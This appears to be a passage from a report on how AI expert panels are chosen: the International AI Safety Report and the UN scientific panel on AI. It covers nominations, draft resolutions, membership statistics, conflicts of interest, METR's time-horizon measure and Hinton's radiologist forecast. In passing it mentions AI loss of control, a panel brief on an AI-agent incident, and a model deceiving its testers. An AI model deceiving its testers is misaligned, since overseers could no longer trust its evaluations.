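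The arrangement does let him change the team quickly. In October and November 2025, he published two short updates between the annual editions. Eighteen people wrote the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), which covered new capabilities and their implications for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Thirteen wrote the second, which had the same main title and covered technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Nicole Wheeler, who works on biological risks, and Sam Manning, who studies AI and jobs, wrote only for the first. Stephen Casper, who studies safeguards, joined for the second.

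### The governments' nominees

The 30 countries on the original Expert Advisory Panel got their seats because Britain had invited them to the AI summit at Bletchley Park. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, joined the panel for the 2025 edition, alongside the EU and the UN, which were already on it. The rules call for a membership review after each AI summit, but the 2026 edition lists no countries beyond the original 30.

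Each government chooses its own nominee, and the rules set no qualifications. For the 2025 edition, 16 of the 30 countries nominated someone who worked for a ministry, agency or other public body. Eight chose someone from a university or research institute, and three chose someone from a company. The other three nominees came from organisations that are harder to classify, such as Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

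The nominees' knowledge of AI varies widely. Canada sent its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, and Britain has twice sent a chief scientific adviser. Brazil, India and South Korea chose professors of computing or engineering. Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. In July 2025 the list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* also included a Turkish director general for EU and foreign relations and a deputy general counsel from the US Department of Commerce. A lawyer or diplomat can tell the writers what a government needs to know, but is less likely to catch an error about how developers train a model. This makes the panel better suited to keeping governments informed than to checking the science. Its members also agree to promote the findings at home.

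The panel has a small formal role and is required to meet only twice for each report. In a February 2024 UK government press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, Bengio promised that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". By 2026, Bengio and colleagues stressed that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and did not endorse any particular policy. That wording also protects the nominees, since government officials can comment on a chapter without committing their ministries to its conclusions.

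*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives the number of nominating countries as 29, and the United States is not on the list. Saif Khan of the Commerce Department was the American nominee for the first two editions, and the United States still had a nominee in July 2025. Bengio has said that American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked why. The officials may have objected to the content, or the decision may have been part of a wider retreat from international bodies, since the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

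The withdrawal had little visible effect on who wrote the report. Eleven of the 33 writers for 2026 worked at American institutions, and Bengio had always been able to appoint them without a US government nomination. The withdrawal may have more effect on whether American officials use the findings.

### How company staff take part

None of the three editions lists a writer employed by a company that sells general-purpose AI. For the interim edition, Bengio also excluded input from private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. The exclusion did not apply to government nominees, so Sony's technology chief sat on the panel.

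Bengio changed the policy for the next edition and invited evidence from companies and civil society. He reasoned that companies had driven most of the recent advances in AI and were also publishing research on its risks. Company staff now comment on drafts. Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Eighteen reviewed the 2026 edition, including OpenAI for the first time. Zhipu had dropped out, and no other Chinese company took its place.

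Civil society groups also review drafts, and their number rose from 19 to 30. At least five of the 30, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and SaferAI, employed someone who wrote for the same edition. The list also includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry.

British officials wrote in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This is accurate if it means neither could dictate the text. But they also praised the "valuable input" of industry leaders, and the writers used such comments where they thought them appropriate. The IPCC publishes the comments it receives and its writers' replies, but the report's rules do not require this, so outsiders have no sure way to check what a company's comments changed.

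### How dissent is recorded, and what critics object to

When panel members disagree with a draft, Bengio and the secretariat first try to find wording that everyone accepts. If they fail, Bengio decides. Members then see a near-final version and can have their differing views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Under the rules, only panel members can do this, not writers or senior advisers.

The interim edition has an appendix of this kind with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. In one he complained about the negative tone. In the other he asked for more on how AI affects education, democracy and the supply of information, and called the lack of human rights assessments "a significant omission". The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no such appendix. Dissent may have moved to footnotes, or the nominees may have been satisfied. In the 2025 edition the contributors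 acknowledged that they still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major", but did not record who held which view.

Pouget and colleagues, who wanted a separate UN assessment alongside this one, criticised the 2024 process because it involved only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, and because Britain had set the procedures alone. The British government has since said that the chair and the panel agreed on the procedures. Both accounts could be true, since Britain published the procedures on the day it announced the panel's members, who could have agreed to them without drafting them. Two of Pouget's co-authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, have also written for the report.

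Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology criticised the report's approach more than its choice of contributors. His field, system safety, treats accidents as failures of whole systems, including the people and organisations that run them. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), he argued that the 2025 edition focused mainly on technical fixes to problems that are partly social. He attributed this to the dominance of computer scientists and software engineers in AI. He also complained that the edition did not explain how contributors had chosen which risks to include, or whether the list was complete.

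Neither Bengio nor the secretariat appears to have answered Dobbe in public, but the 2026 edition partly addresses his objections. The 2025 chapter "Technical approaches to risk management" became "Risk management", with new sections on institutional challenges and society's resilience. Bengio and colleagues also justified their choice of risks by citing the Bletchley Declaration's concern with frontier AI. Shalaleh Rismani, who had written with Dobbe about hazards in AI systems, became a core writer, and Dobbe was an informal reviewer.

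## How the UN scientific panel was chosen, and who is on it

Governments considered two other methods in 2025 before agreeing that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, would recommend a list of members for the UN scientific panel and the General Assembly would vote on it. This left most of the choice to Guterres and the UN offices that reviewed the applications. The panel's chairs cannot pick its members, unlike Bengio, who picks the writers of the International AI Safety Report. The members come from 37 countries, but about four in five are computer scientists.

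### How the selection rule changed

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, led the negotiations. They started from the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarized the first consultations in January and February. The paper called for open nominations under a selection committee but did not specify who would sit on that committee. The later drafts differed in how they divided the choice of members between the Secretary-General and governments.

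| Version (2025) | Secretary-General's part | Governments' part |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Appoints a 20-member Expert Committee and its two co-chairs | Nominate candidates for the Expert Committee; elect a separate Advisory Committee of 40 |
| 15 May | Names half of a 20-member appointment committee | Nominate and elect the other half |
| 4 June | Holds an open call and recommends 40 people | Nominate candidates; vote on the list |
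| 24 June | As on 4 June, with at most two people of one nationality | As on 4 June |
| 17 July | As on 4 June, with at most two people of one affiliation | Vote on the list; no mention of nominations |
| 26 August (adopted) | As on 4 June, with both limits | Nominate candidates; vote on the list |

The March draft would have given the Secretary-General more power over the panel than it gave governments. The Expert Committee he appointed would have defined the areas of research, set up the working groups, chosen their chairs from its own members and overseen everything the panel produced. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* compares these powers with those of the Advisory Committee, which would only "contribute". Governments would have elected the Advisory Committee's 40 members, twice as many as the Secretary-General appointed, and would have had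 to divide the seats equally among the UN's five regional groups.

Business and civil society groups wanted different things from this draft. The International Chamber of Commerce, or ICC (2025), liked the small Expert Committee because it could keep up with the technology. It also wanted company scientists to count towards the mix of disciplines, since much AI expertise is in the private sector. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) called for safeguards against corporate capture and state dominance, and objected that the relationship between the two committees was unclear. The signatories also asked that members keep disclosing their interests after appointment, which the final resolution requires.

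According to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, governments went through the March draft five times before the two ambassadors replaced it in May. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a single panel of 40 people chosen by an Independent Appointment Committee. If the committee had decided by simple majority, neither the governments' ten members nor the Secretary-General's ten could have chosen a panel member without a vote from the other group.

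The May draft would also have created a Plenary on AI, a new body under the General Assembly. It would have met twice a year to elect the governments' half of the committee, discuss the panel's work and give the panel its views. This was the closest any draft came to the IPCC, whose member governments meet regularly to oversee it, although the Plenary would have had no role in approving the panel's text.

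CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records that the June draft dropped both the appointment committee and the Plenary. That draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, asked the Secretary-General to recommend a "closed list" of 40 people. Governments would still vote, but the phrase suggests that they could only accept or reject the whole list, not replace individual names. The Secretary-General gained control over who was on the list but lost the power to appoint the co-chairs, whom the members would elect from among themselves.

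*Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, argued that the May draft had brought important improvements and that the negotiations now needed to get back on track. The organisation's complaint was partly about transparency. A committee with 20 named members would at least have made clear who was responsible for the selection.

The March draft required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality. The 4 June draft only encouraged disclosure, though it extended to "actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". On 24 June the United Nations issued a third revision, which made disclosure compulsory again but left out the words "actual, potential and perceived". A candidate whose interest merely looks like a conflict may therefore find it easier to decide that they need not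 declare it.

The same revision limited the panel to two members of each nationality. Without this limit, choosing members on expertise alone might have given the United States and China a large share of the seats. Governments also excluded UN employees and required that voluntary donations to the panel be public.

The United Nations draft of 17 July changed the text again, applying the limit to affiliation instead of nationality. This would have limited the seats held by a company or university with many strong candidates, but a country with many such institutions could have taken more than two seats. The draft also removed any mention of nominations by governments. For developing countries, it instead added a clause directing the Secretary-General to take into account candidates from places at varying levels of technological development.

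Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) called this the final draft and put it under a silence procedure, meaning it would pass unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. Someone must have resisted or reopened the text, because the version the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August limits both nationality and affiliation and restores nominations by governments. Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc of developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc had wanted a larger part in nominating experts, while rich countries opposed any channel for government influence.

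### The final criteria

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted as resolution 79/325, requires the Secretary-General to select people for their "outstanding expertise in artificial intelligence and related fields". He must also look for "an interdisciplinary perspective" and aim for "geographical and gender balance". He must take into account candidates from a broad range of levels of technological development, including those from developing countries, and give "due consideration to nominations from Member States". The panel can have "no more than two selected candidates of the same nationality or affiliation", and nobody who works for the UN system can serve.

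The resolution does not rank these criteria or reserve seats for any region or discipline. The Assembly used the word "multidisciplinary" for the panel as a whole and "interdisciplinary" for choosing its members. A panel is multidisciplinary if its members come from several fields, but a single computer scientist who works with doctors can have an interdisciplinary perspective. A Secretary-General could therefore satisfy the selection criteria with a panel of mostly computer scientists, as long as their work reached into other fields.

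The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and, if appointed, throughout their term, but it does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. Members must also commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and review. This is a heavier duty than governments' nominees to the International AI Safety Report have.

### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

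Guterres opened the call on 25 September 2025 and closed it on 31 October. Anyone could apply by completing an online form and emailing a CV of up to three pages, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. Applications had to be in English, and the post was unpaid. About one in 65 of the more than 2,600 applicants got a place, compared with more than one in six for the IPCC's seventh assessment.

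The call specified the eligible fields in more detail than the resolution, under three headings. The first was AI itself, including machine learning, robotics, safety and alignment. The second was applied AI, such as in health, climate, agriculture, transport and online misinformation. The third, "related fields", covered ethics, rights, public policy, international law and the effects of AI on society and the economy. An economist or a lawyer could therefore apply, but two of the three headings covered building or using AI.

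A government could also limit who applied to the UN. In Algeria, the higher education ministry allowed seven applications from each regional conference of universities and ten from its research directorate, according to the University of Jijel. The ministry's secretary-general then had to validate the names before the candidates applied. The University of Setif's *Call for Applications* also told researchers to go through a national validation step ten days before they submitted anything to the UN. The UN's instructions did not include this step, but a call is less open to researchers at public universities if the ministry that funds those universities wants to approve applications first.

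Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU); UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture; and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, part of the UN's central administration. In *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, Guterres called this review independent. It was independent of governments, and the ITU and UNESCO have their own governing bodies, but the digital office answers to Guterres.

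The United Nations says it selected the panel in two steps. Reviewers assessed every candidate's expertise, and the UN then chose 40 people, considering disciplines, geography, gender, levels of development and government nominations. It does not explain how reviewers scored the candidates, how many reached the second step or how much a nomination helped. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the people chosen with the people who applied, as they can at the IPCC.

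The General Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2, but about 70 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote. Members voted on all 40 names together, according to the United Nations account of the meeting. Governments could therefore reject the list only as a whole, and Ukraine, which objected to one member, abstained. The UN staff who reduced 2,600 applications to a few dozen probably had more effect on the membership than the governments that voted.

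### Who the 40 members are

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives each person's nationality and a short biography. The tally below uses those entries and puts each member in one main field. Members with a staff or executive post at a company count under companies, even if they are also professors. Professors who have founded a company but do not appear to hold such a post count under universities. The regional rows sort members by nationality into the UN's electoral groups.

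| | Members |
|---|---|
| **Main field** | |
| Computer science and AI | 32 |
| Physics | 2 |
| Economics | 1 |
| Journalism | 1 |
| Medicine | 1 |
| Philosophy | 1 |
| Social science | 1 |
| AI governance | 1 |
| **Employer** | |
| University or academic research institute | 26 |
| Company | 7 |
| Public research body or programme | 3 |
| News organisation or non-profit | 2 |
| Not given | 2 |
| **Regional group** | |
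| Western Europe and others (includes North America, Australia, Israel and Türkiye) | 15 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 |
| Africa | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde runs a firm called CoastGIS and might count as a geographer, but the UN describes her as a scientist in AI. Leslie Teo of Singapore was chief economist at GIC, the country's sovereign wealth fund, and now leads a project that builds language models for South-East Asia. Reclassifying a few such people would not change the overall breakdown much.

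#### Fields

Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who studies children's rights online, is the only member whose main field is social science. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, is the only member from the humanities, unless one counts Martha Palmer, who works in both computer science and linguistics. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that the panel included "physicists, philosophers, computer scientists, journalists, doctors, lawyers, economists", according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Most of those professions have only one representative on the panel.

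The 32 computer scientists work in a range of areas. Mennatallah El-Assady, Juho Kim, Rita Orji and Alvitta Ottley study how people interact with computers. Aleksandra Korolova studies AI's effects on society. Several others apply AI to medicine or the natural sciences. Only the biographies of Qinghua Lu, at Australia's national science agency, and Maximilian Nickel, at Meta, mention work on AI safety or alignment. Bengio also works on safety, through the non-profit LawZero, but most of the panel's AI researchers are known for other work.

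About 80% of the UN panel's members are computer scientists, compared with about 30% of the group that wrote the 2026 International AI Safety Report. This is odd because the UN panel has the broader remit. The difference is partly due to Bengio appointing specialists in AI policy and governance to the report's group, while the UN panel has only one clear representative of that field.

#### Employers

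Four members work for large American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind in Paris, Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. The other three members with company posts are Dramé, Román Orús of the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing, and Andrei Neznamov of Sberbank, the Russian state-owned bank. No member's biography lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

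The count of seven leaves out some commercial ties. Tuka Alhanai, Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski each helped found an AI company while working at a university, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud before becoming director of Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in China. Company staff only comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, but on the UN panel they draft and approve the text alongside the other members.

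#### Nationality and place of work

Twenty members come from the Global South, if it includes China and such wealthy countries as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. At least six of them work at universities in Europe or North America:

- Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso, at the University of Luxembourg
- Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, at Princeton
- Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt, at ETH Zürich
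- Hoda Heidari of Iran, at Carnegie Mellon
- Rita Orji of Nigeria, at Dalhousie University in Canada
- Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, at Washington University in St Louis

Half the panel's members come from the Global South, but at most 35% work there, compared with 42% of the IPCC's current authors. The gap is widest for Africa. Of the eight African members, only Marivate in South Africa and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Uganda have their main post at an African university.

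Bissyandé works abroad but still has ties to Burkina Faso, his home country, where he co-founded an AI centre at a university. No European or North American member lists a workplace in the Global South.

The limit on nationality does little to restrict where members work. China, Germany and the United States each have the maximum of two nationals on the panel, but at least seven members work in the United States, and at least ten work for American universities or companies. Two universities have also reached the limit on affiliation. Dieng and Korolova teach at Princeton, and El-Assady and Bernhard Schölkopf are professors at ETH Zürich. Without this limit, a few famous universities might have had more seats.

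The regional totals also differ from those in the March draft. An equal division of the 40 seats would have given each regional group eight. Instead, the Western group has 15, Asia-Pacific ten, Africa eight, Latin America and the Caribbean four, and Eastern Europe three. An equal division would have taken the decision about regional balance away from the Secretary-General, but it would not have been fairer by every standard, because Asia-Pacific has more than half of the world's people and Eastern Europe has a small share.

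The panel has 19 women and 21 men. The IPCC took more than three decades to reach a similar proportion among its authors.

### Co-chairs and working groups

The members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio is from Canada, and Ressa is from the Philippines, where she co-founded the news site Rappler. The members may also elect up to three vice-chairs, but the official list showed none in September 2026.

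Bengio has much less formal power over the UN panel than over the International AI Safety Report. He may still have considerable informal influence, because he has chaired three editions of the report and is the most cited member of a panel made up mostly of computer scientists. Ressa told governments that the panel had relied on the report as an important source. Agreement between the two groups about a risk is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had different chairs and had worked separately.

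The co-chairs described the panel's working methods to the General Assembly on 19 June. The members had divided the work between seven groups:

1. advances in AI science;
2. uses in society, including other sciences, health, education and agriculture;
3. the economy, including labour, productivity and development;
4. security, systems and the environment;
5. human rights, information and democracy;
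6. culture, human flourishing, autonomy and child safety;
7. management practice, capacity building and reliability.

Each member ranked the groups and chose where to contribute. Only the first group covers the science of AI. Since only eight members come from other fields, computer scientists must have drafted much of the material on jobs, rights and culture, unless those groups were very small. Members could consult outside experts informally, but in June Bengio still described a formal system for this as a future possibility.

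A volunteer in each working group kept it on schedule but had no extra say in its conclusions. In April the members met in Madrid, after Spain offered to host them, and decided to create a smaller editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. The editorial group made urgent decisions about the text and met weekly, and any other member could attend. Most members had two or three meetings a week. The panel had less than four months between its first meeting and its preliminary report on 1 July.

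All this work is unpaid. A professor or company scientist can often treat it as part of a salaried job, but someone who runs a small organisation or works freelance may have to give up income. The lack of pay probably favours people with secure posts at large institutions, who make up most of the panel. The UN does not publish figures on who declined to apply for this reason, so nobody can measure the effect.

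### The secretariat and the drafting

The March draft named the digital office, the ITU and UNESCO as the UN bodies that would support the panel. Governments later removed the names. Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for money and mandates, and that governments did not want to hand the secretariat to the digital office. The final resolution instead asks the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system, including its working group on AI.

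The digital office got the job anyway. Its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat, which includes people from the ITU and UNESCO, so the bodies that reviewed the candidates now also support the members they helped choose. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) called for a clear separation between the secretariat and the scientific work, because the digital office has its own policy aims. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

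The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Its staff handle logistics and administration and provide "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", which could cover anything from finding papers to writing first drafts. The co-chairs say the members wrote the preliminary report themselves, in their groups. But Mila, which also helps to run the International AI Safety Report, reported that several people from its community contributed. Bengio's biography is the only one on the official list that mentions Mila, so the other contributors from Mila were probably not panel members.

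The resolution asks the Secretary-General to provide this support "within existing resources". On 4 February, a South African journalist told Guterres that the UN had no such resources and expected to run out of money by July. Guterres replied that he was sure he would find funds for a purpose of global interest, according to the UN transcript. Donors have since paid for some of the work, and Ahmed (2026) questioned the donors' links to AI companies in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*. In June, Bengio asked governments to keep funding in-person meetings.

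### Rules of procedure

Governments set the IPCC's procedures, but the UN resolution leaves most of the UN panel's procedures unspecified. Oweke thinks governments adopted a vague text because they failed to agree on detailed principles. In his view, the co-chairs and any vice-chairs are responsible for setting the rules and then applying them. This protects the panel from governments that might use procedure to weaken its findings, but it also means that the people bound by the rules write them.

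Ressa told the General Assembly that members draft collectively and that any of them can challenge wording, add evidence or record that they cannot support a statement, in which case "that dissent stays visible". She acknowledged that the need for agreement among 40 people makes a text more moderate, and called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Tucker and colleagues found little visible dissent in the published version, apart from a general notice that no member endorses every point.

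In June the European Union asked how the members managed conflicts of interest and scientific disagreements. In July, after the preliminary report came out, Tucker and colleagues were still calling for a published method explaining how the panel sets priorities and what counts as consensus.

The panel can also publish briefs between annual reports, which leave less time for such procedures. It released the first brief, about an incident involving AI agents at OpenAI, as an advance unedited version on 21 September. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) still gave the panel's membership as 40.

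All of their terms end on 11 February 2029. The March draft would have given the first Expert Committee shorter terms so that new members would overlap with old ones, but the final resolution has no such arrangement and no procedure for replacing someone who resigns. Governments may revise the panel's terms of reference when they review the UN's digital agreement in 2027.

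## The case for panels led by AI researchers

People who want AI researchers to lead the panels argue mainly that the work requires technical competence. A panel on AI risk has to judge what current systems can do, how far to trust the tests of them, and whether people could lose control of a future system. The evidence comes from experiments that people who have never run one can easily misread, so the argument favors contributory expertise. Supporters add that the field changes within months, and that a small group of scientists can write quickly and gives governments less opportunity to bargain over the text.

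The argument is convincing for questions about the technology itself. It is much weaker for questions about how the technology will affect jobs or public services, as a famous forecast about radiologists shows.

### How people misread technical evidence

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes a widely quoted measure of AI progress called the time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time.

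In January, METR (2026) published a note by one of the measure's main developers on how people misread it. Models usually finish the test tasks much faster than people do, so the time horizon is not how long a model can work alone, as many assume. Employers also cannot safely automate every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The estimates are imprecise too. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

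These misreadings have spread widely. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists have used the chart to claim that human-level AI is close, and people worried about safety have used it as evidence that catastrophe is coming. Some chief executives have changed their companies' strategies. The chart measures neither the number of jobs AI can replace nor the chance of an AI takeover.

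METR's note also explains why scores on most AI tests tend to overstate how well a model does in ordinary work. Companies train their models on tasks that a computer can mark automatically, and test designers rely on the same kind of task. Someone who has built such tests knows to look for this problem.

Technical experts can also misread the evidence. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for using unrealistic tasks and a small, biased sample of people, and calls the graph's popularity a sign of how easily "flawed research can win even expert assent". Tom Cunningham, an economist on METR's staff, raised one of the doubts in METR's own note, that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. A panel needs members who know how researchers make these tests, but people from other fields may be better at spotting some of the flaws.

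### Speed and political pressure

Time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months before METR's note, and METR was running short of tasks long enough to test new models. A panel member who needed six months to learn the field would by then have learned about systems that developers had already replaced.

Pouget and colleagues argue on political grounds that independent scientists could discuss forecasts and scenarios more freely than a group that included governments, because uncertain claims are the easiest to politicise. They mention the accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts to secure a compromise.

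Small size alone does not protect a panel from politics, because each appointment matters more in a group of 15 than in a group of 600, and fewer people can challenge a shared assumption. A rule that stops governments from changing the text is better protection.

### Carnegie's proposal for two reports

Pouget and colleagues' proposal came out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Their main claim was that no single body could be fast, rigorous and inclusive enough. They expected that covering more topics would win over more countries but also slow the work and create more to disagree about. So they proposed splitting the work between a broad UN report and an annual report on advanced AI written by scientists.

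An international group of independent academics would have editorial control of the annual report. Policymakers would have little input beyond, for example, endorsing the questions it addressed. This would keep the scientific independence of the International AI Safety Report but share among the group the power that Bengio holds alone.

Pouget and colleagues considered three hosts for the annual report. The network of national AI safety institutes had technical staff and links to companies, but few member countries. The OECD had long experience producing annual expert reports, but was unlikely to include China as an equal. The International Science Council, a global body of scientific organizations, was more independent and inclusive, but often had to raise money project by project and might have less leverage with companies.

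They also proposed that trusted intermediaries collect test results and usage figures from companies, remove sensitive details and pass the rest to researchers. If this worked, a panel could learn much of what companies know without appointing their staff.

The UN could formally request the annual reports, and the two bodies could share advisers. But Pouget and colleagues warned the UN against relying solely on the scientists' report for advanced AI, because countries that felt excluded might reject its findings. They pointed out that a report can have influence without any formal link. The British government's 2006 Stern Review of the economics of climate change influenced the UN's work because it was good and relevant.

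The UN instead chose a broad panel without governments as co-authors. Pouget and colleagues had feared that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. They conceded, however, that if the world could have only one process, a UN-led scientific report was probably the most workable.

### The Oxford design

By spring 2025, governments were negotiating the terms of a single UN panel. Robert Trager, a core contributor to the Carnegie paper, helped write a response to the March draft of the UN resolution. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed separating scientists from governments within one organisation, with the following bodies.

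| Body | Members | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Committee | 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government | Appoints the working groups; drafts the annual report |
| Four working groups | 15 to 20 outside experts in each | Report on their subjects every six months; publish special reports |
| Advisory Council | 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years | Approves the Expert Committee's members and the annual report |
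| Industry council and civil society council | Representatives of companies and of civil society | Comment on drafts; add footnotes if their members agree unanimously |

The UN's digital office would set the criteria for the Expert Committee, and the Secretary-General would propose a list for the council of states to approve. The committee would exclude anyone who worked for a government or company, or earned significant money consulting for one, but former employees could join. Each working group could include up to three members with ties to industry or civil society, so that the groups would have up-to-date information.

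The working groups would cover capabilities and risks, effects on the economy and society, access to AI, and the UN's development goals. Specialists on the committee would chair these groups, and generalists might combine the results into the annual report. Each group would have an organisation as vice-chair, because Morse and colleagues expected some experts to leave over the workload and an organisation would retain what the group had learned. They suggested the UK AI Security Institute for the group on capabilities and risks.

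The design was meant to balance disciplines, regions and genders across the four groups as a whole, but not within each one. AI researchers could therefore fill most of the seats in the group on capabilities, and economists and sociologists most of those in the group on effects. This makes the design less purely technical than its description of the committee as "technical experts" suggests.

The Oxford design is also larger. Its committee and working groups would have 75 to 100 members in total, at least about twice as many as the UN panel. It would not keep politics out either, because with all 40 states voting, 27 could change any sentence in the annual report against the scientists' wishes, and a single state could add a dissenting footnote. Voting this way is much faster than the IPCC's line-by-line consensus, and states that had approved a report might be more willing to use it. But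 governments have no vote on the UN panel's findings, which protects its text better than the Oxford design would have.

### Calls for specialists in catastrophic risk

Some AI safety advocates cared more about whether the panel would include people who study catastrophic risk than about its structure. When the General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, they saw a chance to make more governments aware of such risks, provided the UN appointed serious safety researchers. They feared that without those researchers, the panel might give work that sped up AI development a reputation for safety. One advocate expected catastrophic risk to get little attention at first because the panel had many other interests to represent. Others suggested that safety researchers from less represented countries apply, since the limit of two members per nationality improved their chances.

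The advocates had a reasonable point about expertise, because "AI researcher" covers many specialisms. Someone who builds systems for reading medical scans may never have studied whether a model can deceive its testers. The UN appointed few safety specialists to its panel. But the panel's first brief was about loss of control, so the advocates were at least partly wrong about what such a panel would neglect. Bengio's role as co-chair may help explain that choice of topic.

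Many specialists in catastrophic risk entered the field because they already thought the danger was serious. They know the evidence best, but a panel made up mostly of them could overestimate how widely other researchers share their concern.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Someone who builds AI systems does not necessarily know how hospitals or employers will use them. The best-known example is a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI and now a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and advised people to stop training radiologists. Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that Bengio and Richard Sutton, another leading AI researcher, were on stage and did not object.

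Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton had the expertise to judge whether AI could learn to diagnose from images, but whether hospitals would then need fewer radiologists depended on many things outside his expertise.

Hospitals did not need fewer radiologists. The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, according to the American College of Radiology. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* describes another study, which found a rise of about 12% between 2010 and 2022, barely more than population growth. Both periods began before the forecast, so they are only a rough guide to what happened after it. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reported that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, the year of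 the forecast, to 400.

There was still a shortage of radiologists in 2026. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports 7,469 job postings for radiologists in May and average pay of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In November, Jones (2026) wrote in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that radiologists were still in demand and that health systems were struggling to staff the imaging teams around them. He was more concerned that AI was taking over the routine work on which beginners used to learn.

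Several causes lay outside computer science. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images, according to an estimate Gans cites, and the rest on work such as supervising scans and talking to other doctors. When AI made scans cheaper and quicker to read, doctors ordered more of them. American public health insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

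Hinton has since explained his mistake. In Big Technology's interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said he had not expected demand to grow and "didn't know enough about radiologists and what they do". He had based his idea of the job on a former student who became a radiologist, disliked dealing with people, and only interpreted scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. In 2025, he said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

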